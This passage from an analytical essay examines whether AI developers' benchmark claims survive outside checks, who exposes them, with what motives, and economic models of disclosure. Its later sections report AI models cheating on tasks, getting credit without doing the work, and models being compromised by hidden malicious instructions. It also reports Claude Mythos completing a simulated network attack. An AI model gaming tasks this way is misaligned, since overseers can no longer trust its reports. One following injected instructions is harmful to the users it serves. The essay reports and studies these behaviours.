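where c is the length of the task. With r set to 0.0001 for illustration, the accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Three more disks could therefore take a model from almost perfect to almost hopeless, and a chart of accuracy by number of disks would look like a sudden collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task, including Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. (The paper discloses that Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.) The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. The researchers' explanation would also account for Apple's finding that giving models the solution method didn't help, since a model can know the method and still make mistakes carrying it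 out. It accounts less well for Apple's observation that models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, even though they got past move 100 with 10.

Several reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out a Tower of Hanoi solution of a few hundred moves, and only this part of Apple's finding has held up. It matters to anyone who wants a model to do long, repetitive work without mistakes. It doesn't establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning, and a person writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

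Software around the models can also catch or prevent such slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps without a mistake, about as many as 20 disks require. This tests the system rather than the model's own reasoning, and the paper acknowledges that a model working alone would almost surely fail. Apple's result is about models working alone, so it can't show what products built on them can do.

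Marcus still considers Apple vindicated. In April 2026 he cited a Tufts University study in which the best robot-control model completed a three-block version of Tower of Hanoi 34% of the time, compared with 95% for a hybrid that included a conventional planning program. With four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the robot-control models never did. The study supports his case for hybrid systems, though he acknowledges that this hybrid was purpose-built. It is weak evidence for Apple's claim because the robot-control models also had to see and move real or simulated objects, while the models Apple tested only had to produce text.

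### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Its *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. The claims about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities caused the most alarm. Anthropic reported that Mythos scored 83.1% on one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

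Sceptics suspected that this was partly marketing. *against credulous ai hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that readers should treat model releases as advertising to customers and investors. The writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, called the gain of about 16 points solid incremental progress. The same gain cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

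Marcus made a more detailed case in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had made the job easier than in real life by testing Mythos with an important protection switched off. He also argued that models anyone could download had done a fair amount of the same work, though in a simplified version, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, but he accepted that the demonstration was a reason to improve regulation and security.

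#### The British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos. The hardest one Mythos completed was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level security challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

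Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the attempts were independent, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But three complete runs are enough to show that Mythos could do something no model had done in AISI's earlier tests.

AISI's result contradicts the idea that Mythos's cyber skill was mostly publicity. It doesn't settle Marcus's doubt about real conditions, because the simulated network had no active defenders and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

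AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos later completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company-network attack in 3 of 10, matching Mythos's original result. With so few attempts, the difference between six and three could easily be chance. Anthropic was therefore right that its model had reached a new level, but OpenAI's model soon reached it too.

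#### Whether Mythos was ahead of the trend

In May a second argument began over how unusual Mythos was. METR estimated that an early version had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This estimate was near the limit of what METR could measure with its tasks. Some people on social media took it as a sign of runaway progress, and Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

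He wrote on X that Mythos was "not actually off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and so covers a wider range of skills than METR's tasks. Marcus also thought much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters, so it did not prove that developers could keep improving models just by making them larger.

The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that earlier Claude models had scored lower on the index than their other results suggested. If Mythos had caught up with the general trend, then it had jumped ahead of the trend for Claude models.

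Marcus's argument that people had overreacted to Mythos may have relied on data from Anthropic, the model's developer. Benjamin Todd noted that Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos, and that on Anthropic's own version of the index the model represented about six months of progress in just over two months. A reader replied that Anthropic's figure and the "on trend" estimate Marcus relied on both used Anthropic's data.

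Marcus asked whether AI progress as a whole had sped up, while AISI examined what Mythos could do to a particular kind of network. A model can fit the existing trend and still be the first to complete an attack, especially when the trend is steep. AISI had described cyber performance as improving rapidly even before Mythos.

### Scores that held up

AISI did not try to reproduce Anthropic's 83.1%, so its test supports the general claim but not the specific figure. Some developers' numbers have held up in outside checks. GPQA-Diamond scores held up when Epoch AI compared them with independent runs. GPT-4's reported score on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam was 75.7%, and Martínez's retest got 75.6%. ARC Prize itself measured GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

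Neither three examples nor a list of exposures can show how often developers' claims are accurate. The press may cover a failed score for weeks but rarely reports one that is confirmed. The audits of Chatbot Arena, SWE-bench and FrontierMath don't show how often claims are accurate either, because each covered a single test and focused mostly on faults in the test itself. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list every score the main developers published in a year, choose some at random, and rerun them under the stated conditions.

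## Who did the exposing and what they stood to gain

People check the developers' claims they have a reason to check, and nobody retests a random sample. Most of these people gain something when a claim fails. The table lists the main challenges, roughly in the order the claims were made. The time runs from the claim, or from the release of the test, to the first public challenge.

| Claim or score | First public challenge | Time taken | Evidence | Challenger's known interest |
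|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's self-driving film | Anonymous sources in The New York Times | About 5 years | Accounts of the filming | Readers for the paper; sources' motives unknown |
| Nate's automated shopping | Journalists | About 3 years | Press investigation | Readers |
| GPT-4's exam results | Horace He, then AI Snake Oil | Days | Old and new contest problems | AI Snake Oil specialises in criticising hype |
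| GPT-4's bar exam percentile | Eric Martínez | 2 months | Published score charts | An academic publication |
| School-maths scores (GSM8K) | Scale AI | About 2½ years | A fresh version of the test | Sells private tests and data |
| Google's Gemini video | Parmy Olson, Bloomberg | Days | Google's own answers | Readers |
| Devin's Upwork job | Carl Brown | 1 month | Cognition's video and the client's request | Viewers for his channel |
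| Reflection 70B | Artificial Analysis | 2 days | Test of the downloadable model | Its standing as a tester |
| Qwen2.5's maths scores | Wu and colleagues | Under a year | Half-deleted questions | An academic publication |
| o3's 25% on FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 4 months | Test of the released model | OpenAI had paid for the benchmark |
| Grok 3's chart | An OpenAI employee | Days | xAI's own figures | Employer sells a competing model |
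| Sakana's fast kernels | @main_horse | Within 4 days | Published kernels | Standing among programmers |
| Llama 4 Maverick's second place | Users, then LMArena | Days | Comparison of two versions | LMArena's reputation |
| Chatbot Arena's fairness | Singh and colleagues | About 2 years | Public data, automated questions, own entries | Most worked at Cohere, a rival developer |
| SWE-bench Verified scores | A researcher at Meta | About a year | Records of agents' steps | Employer sells or promotes competing models |
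| GPT-5's ten Erdős problems | Thomas Bloom | Days | Knowledge of his own list | The accuracy of his website |
| Cursor's web browser | embedding-shapes | 2 days | Public code | Standing among programmers |
| GPT-6 Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | Same day | Scores with both harnesses | The authority of its benchmark |
| OpenAI's Lean version of its Navier–Stokes paper | Bastounis and colleagues | Under 3 months | Side-by-side reading | An academic publication |
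| Claude's enzyme discovery | A research group in Copenhagen | Days | Its own earlier work | Credit for the discovery |

Some of these challenges settled the matter, while others, such as the one about the enzyme, only raised a fair doubt.

### Signs of a motive

Financial interests are usually the easiest to find, but they only show what somebody could gain or lose. Epoch AI had received funding from OpenAI for the FrontierMath benchmark, but it still published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had announced.

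Timing is weaker evidence of motive. A convenient date proves little, because people also publish when their work is finished. The data company Datacurve criticised SWE-bench Pro while launching its own benchmark. Yann LeCun made his accusation about Llama 4 as he was leaving Meta to start a company. In spring 2025, LMArena disputed Singh and colleagues' study of its leaderboard. That May, in *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, it announced $100 million of investment, so it was probably negotiating with investors while defending its methods.

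A more useful sign is whether a critic also reports bad news about its own side. Cursor's study of copied programming answers found that Cursor's own model lost more points on SWE-bench Pro than any other. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified exposed mistakes by reviewers OpenAI had hired. Admissions like these are persuasive because they cost something. (A company that understands this could make a small admission to win trust for a larger attack.)

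Outsiders learn the least from people's stated reasons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, hopes the company's public safety tests will start a "race to the top". He may well mean it, but a company that sells safety testing would also have a commercial reason to say so.

Even with all these signs, a motive often stays uncertain. The researchers at Scale AI may have wanted a publication while their employer wanted customers, and one paper could serve both aims. Outsiders also see only the criticism that a tester chose to publish. A tester that dropped unflattering results about a customer would have the same public record as one that had found none.

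### When the motive matters

If anyone can repeat a check, as with the complaint about xAI's chart, the checker's motive justifies repeating it but not rejecting the result.

Motive matters much more when the evidence is somebody's word. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accusation is true change as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(accusation if true) / P(accusation if false)

Suppose a former employee accuses a company of faking a score, and a reader initially thinks the charge is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that the employee would make the charge 80% of the time if it were true. If it were false, someone with nothing to gain might still make it 5% of the time, so the reader should now be 94% sure it is true. If a grudge or a new company raises that 5% to 40%, the reader should be only 67% sure. Public evidence reduces this problem, since a false accusation is less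 attractive when others can quickly disprove it.

Motives also affect which claims get checked. A rival is likely to test a model that its customers are switching to, and a journalist is likely to look into a famous company. Both may overlook a modest exaggeration by an obscure start-up.

### Rivals

Rival developers gain customers when a competitor's claim fails, but they also profit from the general belief that AI is improving fast. Investors and customers who lost that belief would spend less on every developer. This may be why rivals' public objections tend to be narrow. The complaint about the Grok 3 chart concerned one missing score. It didn't question how much a 30-problem exam can show about any model, perhaps because OpenAI advertised its own results on such exams.

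The dispute over the Mathematical Olympiad was similar. Google DeepMind's staff were announcing a gold medal of their own, and they criticised OpenAI's timing and grading but not the idea that a gold medal is a meaningful achievement for an AI model.

Companies with less to lose have made broader criticisms. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it risked less by publishing a paper that questioned whether reasoning models reason. Cohere had run no private tests on Chatbot Arena before its research, so discrediting private testing threatened Meta's and Google's results far more than its own. OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench tests fit this pattern less well, because they cast doubt on scores OpenAI had advertised as well as on its competitors'.

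### Leaderboards that sell to the companies they rank

Exposing a misleading entry protects a leaderboard owner's reputation. But the owner also needs developers to submit models, and sometimes needs them as customers.

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at Berkeley and earned nothing in its first two and a half years. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of research for investors, it became a company in April 2025, and its first investors valued it at $600 million a month later. They included the University of California's investment office and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which argued that the site had become the de facto standard for companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI.

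In September 2025 LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that it says is for "enterprises, model labs, and developers" (LMArena). Early in 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). The venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California led the round, and Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed also took part.

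LMArena put its annualised consumption run rate (one period's use of the service, scaled up to a year) at over $30 million in December 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*. Felicis had written that the company was on track for more than $25 million in revenue by the end of the year. That figure was probably annualised too, because the service was only four months old and would have brought in only about $10 million even if customers had used it at December's rate from the first day.

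Many of those customers are developers that the leaderboard ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that even the appearance of bias could hurt the business, because the paid service depends on public trust in the ranking. LMArena therefore has a strong reason to keep the ranking honest. But there are only a few leading developers, so losing one as a customer would hurt immediately, while public trust might take years to erode.

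LMArena publicly criticised Meta within days of the Llama 4 launch, before it had a paid service. Criticising a large customer would be harder now. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* partly settle the matter in advance by committing the company to take down a model that differs from the version it tested.

Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* describes the same conflict at another leaderboard, whose main paying customers are the developers it ranks. Design Arena sells them access, data and information about their models' performance. The conflict may be hard to avoid, since few other customers need such detailed comparisons of models.

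#### The nonprofits

ARC Prize and Epoch AI are nonprofits, but they still depend on developers. ARC Prize relies on early access to models, has accepted testing credits from OpenAI, and asks readers to help fund its benchmarks. It gains attention when a famous model does badly on its puzzles and again when a later one does well, so it has more reason to keep its puzzles at the centre of the discussion than to favour one outcome.

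Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise. Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, had paid for a pilot version. Commissioning hundreds of original problems from professional mathematicians is expensive, and the organisations most willing to pay may be those that want to test their own models. After the dispute over OpenAI's role, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public from the start about sponsors and their access to the data.

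METR, also a nonprofit, relies on donations. It has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but accepts free model access and computing credits. It depends on developers for access, which is how OpenAI obtained the right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Companies that sell tests and data

Artificial Analysis, which exposed the problem with Reflection 70B, sells research to companies that build or buy AI. Its rankings would be of little use to customers if it accepted developers' scores without checking them. The firm also needs developers' cooperation to test their models before release.

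Scale AI published its fresh version of GSM8K in 2024. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The investment came too late to bias that study, but if Scale ran a similar one today, it would be comparing its largest shareholder's models with those of Meta's competitors. Readers would want to see the questions, or at least have an outsider check them, before accepting a result that favoured Meta.

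Gray Swan, founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, is an unusually clear example of mixed interests. It tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells software that protects them. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and reports a $40 million investment led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. In October 2026, Gray Swan and leading AI developers offered a $300,000 prize pool for people who could find weaknesses in models.

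On 1 December 2026 the company launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 safety benchmarks. It had developed 12 of them with Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips. Most of the 17 don't measure capability, but one measures how often a model gets credit for a task without doing it. This kind of cheating is why GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was so uncertain.

Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It tests models privately for developers as separate work. This arrangement is better than letting a developer pay for its own public score, but the money for the public tests presumably comes from investors and customers, and some of those customers are developers.

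Nvidia's work with Gray Swan evidently didn't lead to a flattering score, which is somewhat reassuring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the model most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks. An Nvidia model was also among the worst at avoiding cheating.

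Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Gray Swan's named customers, took the first seven places on the cheating test. This could reflect favouritism, but the companies may also have worked harder on the problem or learned from Gray Swan's private tests what to fix. Google's results don't suggest a simple preference either way. Gemini 4 Argon resisted malicious instructions better than any other model, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases. Gray Swan has published the underlying results under a licence that lets others use them, so outsiders can check for bias.

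### Academics, journalists, hobbyists and insiders

Academics gain publications and citations, so they have a reason to present a result in its most striking form. The Chatbot Arena study's headline gain of 112% and Wu and colleagues' explanation of random rewards both went beyond the evidence, but each paper described its experiment in enough detail for readers to notice.

Journalists can attract readers by reporting both an impressive claim and later challenges to it. VentureBeat covered the launch of Reflection 70B enthusiastically, then reported the fraud accusations. Headlines can also make an accusation sound stronger. 404 Media's headline, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, emphasised favouritism, the part of the Arena study with the weakest support, though the article also included LMArena's reply that some of the numbers were wrong.

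Hobbyists such as @main_horse and embedding-shapes mostly gain standing among people who share their interests. A pseudonymous critic has little to fear from the company and little to lose from being wrong. Having little to lose matters less when the evidence is a program anyone can run than when the accusation is about intent, such as the charge of fraud against Matt Shumer, which remains unproven.

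Insiders know the most but also risk the most, since they may lose their jobs, shares in the company or future work in a small industry. They therefore often speak anonymously or wait until they leave. Leaving removes some of the pressure but can give them a new interest, as it did for LeCun. Ashok Elluswamy still worked at Tesla when he testified about its film, but he had no choice about the subject, so it is harder to attribute his testimony to anything he hoped to gain.

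### How interested parties can reveal the truth

Courts don't require lawyers to be neutral. Each side presents the evidence that helps it, and the judge or jury learns from both. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when this kind of competition brings out all the relevant facts.

In some models of persuasion, parties try to influence a decision with information that the decision-maker can verify. A party may stay silent, but it can't successfully lie. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the central result that the truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known.

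The reasoning takes only a few steps. Let θ be the truth, x a false belief that readers might settle on, and uᵢ(x) the benefit to party i when readers believe x. Suppose that for every such θ and x there is a party i who can prove θ and for whom

uᵢ(θ) > uᵢ(x)

A false belief cannot last if some party would gain by proving the truth and would do so. For example, when two developers compete for the same customers, any credit that readers wrongly give to one hurts the other, so the other has a reason to correct the mistake.

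Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker knows enough and is suitably sceptical. For example, if every developer has run a certain benchmark and can prove its score, sceptical buyers assume that any developer who stays silent got the lowest possible score. Every developer with a better score then publishes it, so any who stay silent do have the lowest score. Competition isn't generally enough for a less sophisticated audience, but it can make up for a lack of knowledge and scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

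#### Why silence is hard to interpret

A developer may be silent because it never ran the test. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) includes this possibility in its model, which makes it easy to calculate how much a developer can hide.

Suppose there is a chance p that a developer has tested whether its model is reliable. A result gives a probability that the model is reliable, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The developer hides results below some threshold t and publishes the rest. A reader who sees nothing should then believe that the model is reliable with probability

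[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The first part of the numerator covers developers who ran no test, and the second covers those hiding a bad result. A developer publishes a result only if it is better than what readers would assume from silence, so the threshold t must equal this formula. If p is ¾, then t = ⅓, and the developer can hide the worst third of its results even when readers are fully rational. Half of all silent developers have a bad result, and the other half have none.

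Private testing helped developers partly because the public couldn't tell from an ordinary Chatbot Arena score whether a company had tried one version or 27.

#### Who can prove what

Milgrom and Roberts's result depends on somebody with an opposing interest having the evidence. Rivals and other testers often have it when a model is on public sale. But only OpenAI had access to the version of o3 it previewed in December, and only Nate had the data on its own automation rate.

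*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor watching an "impressive demonstration" of a company's new technology. Nate's investors were in a similar position, and no competitor could have shown them how Nate really completed customers' orders.

Leaderboards can limit the proof as well. LMArena (2025) acknowledged that it released only a fraction of the data it collected.

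It can make a great difference whether competitors can reveal facts about each other or only about themselves. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug is more likely to work for them, and the other half buy a drug only if its chance is above 50%. Each company can publish information that shows every patient whether its own drug will work, or publish nothing. These are their shares of the patients, with company 1's share first:

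| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only company 2 publishes, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. Half of all patients always buy something, and the remaining 80% of that half choose company 1, which gives it 40% of the total. Each company does better by not publishing, whatever the other does, so neither publishes, even though both would sell more if both did.

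The outcome can change completely if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would then want to publish the results for its competitor's drug. AI developers can test a rival's released model, but not the rival's training data, discarded attempts or private variants. Only the developer itself can disclose those, and most have disclosed little.

Competition can even make sellers less honest when buyers can't verify their claims. In the experiment reported in *Trust me* (2022), sellers could lie about the quality of their goods, and those with poor products lied more when they had competitors. Buyers didn't become suspicious enough. They bought more often and ended up with a poor product more often. A laboratory market is much simpler than the market for AI, but AI developers also compete partly through demonstrations and internal scores that buyers can't verify.

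#### Claims that suit every developer

Some misleading impressions don't harm any of the parties who could correct them. If all the leading developers fit their models to the same benchmarks, each appears to be improving faster than it is, and if one of them exposed the practice, its own scores would suffer too. Cohere had not relied on private tests, so it was the kind of critic one would expect.

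Fear of retaliation may have a similar effect. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when parties can respond to each other, they may all stay quiet because one revelation would provoke others. xAI answered the complaint about its chart by criticising OpenAI's, and a company that expected such a response might decide not to complain.

People outside the industry can expose overstated claims that insiders keep quiet about, because they have no scores to protect. Apple's critics and the academics who studied contamination had other interests, but few of them depended on people trusting any particular benchmark. More often, they lacked access or money.

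#### Who pays for the check

A careful check can be expensive, as ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra were, and everyone can use the result. Suppose a check costs $20,000 and would save each of 10,000 customers $50. Together they would save $500,000, but no single customer would pay for the check. Economists call this a public goods problem, and Gentzkow and Kamenica note that it can reduce the supply of information that is costly to produce.

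A rival may pay the full cost of checking a claim if it expects to win enough sales. Otherwise the money has to come from donors, investors, universities or the developers themselves. The finances of LMArena and Epoch AI show how easily developers become the most practical source of funding.

Parties can also reveal less of what they already know when disclosure has drawbacks for them, such as the work of preparing evidence or the loss of secrets to competitors. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that competition never leaves the receiver of the information worse off when disclosure is provable and has no such drawbacks. Kartik and colleagues show that competition can leave the receiver worse off when disclosure does have them.

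In the earlier example, suppose publishing costs a developer as much as it gains from raising readers' belief by 15 percentage points. The threshold for publishing then rises from ⅓ to ½. A developer whose result is exactly 50% does equally well either way, because publishing leaves it with the equivalent of 35% (50 minus 15), and readers also believe 35% if it stays silent.

A second informed party makes the developer less willing to publish, even if that party is an opponent. The developer expects the other party's evidence to move readers, on average, from 35% towards the developer's own estimate of 50%, so it would get part of the benefit without publishing. The reader gains a new source but gets less from the developer, and can be worse off overall.

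The model assumes that readers understand all this, so an actual opponent may be far more useful than it suggests. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages, which AI is beginning to test. Each additional manuscript in OpenAI's mass release of mathematics made specialists less likely to have time to check any of the others.

In Kartik and colleagues' model, punishing concealment leads both the developer and the other party with evidence to disclose more. When hiding a bad result is penalized, readers think better of a silent developer than the developer's own evidence justifies. The developer expects the other party's evidence to correct that impression, so silence becomes less attractive. The paper's example of a penalty is the $70 million fine US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims about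 deaths and injuries.

Few AI developers face anything comparable for withholding a test result, such as the scores of versions they discarded.
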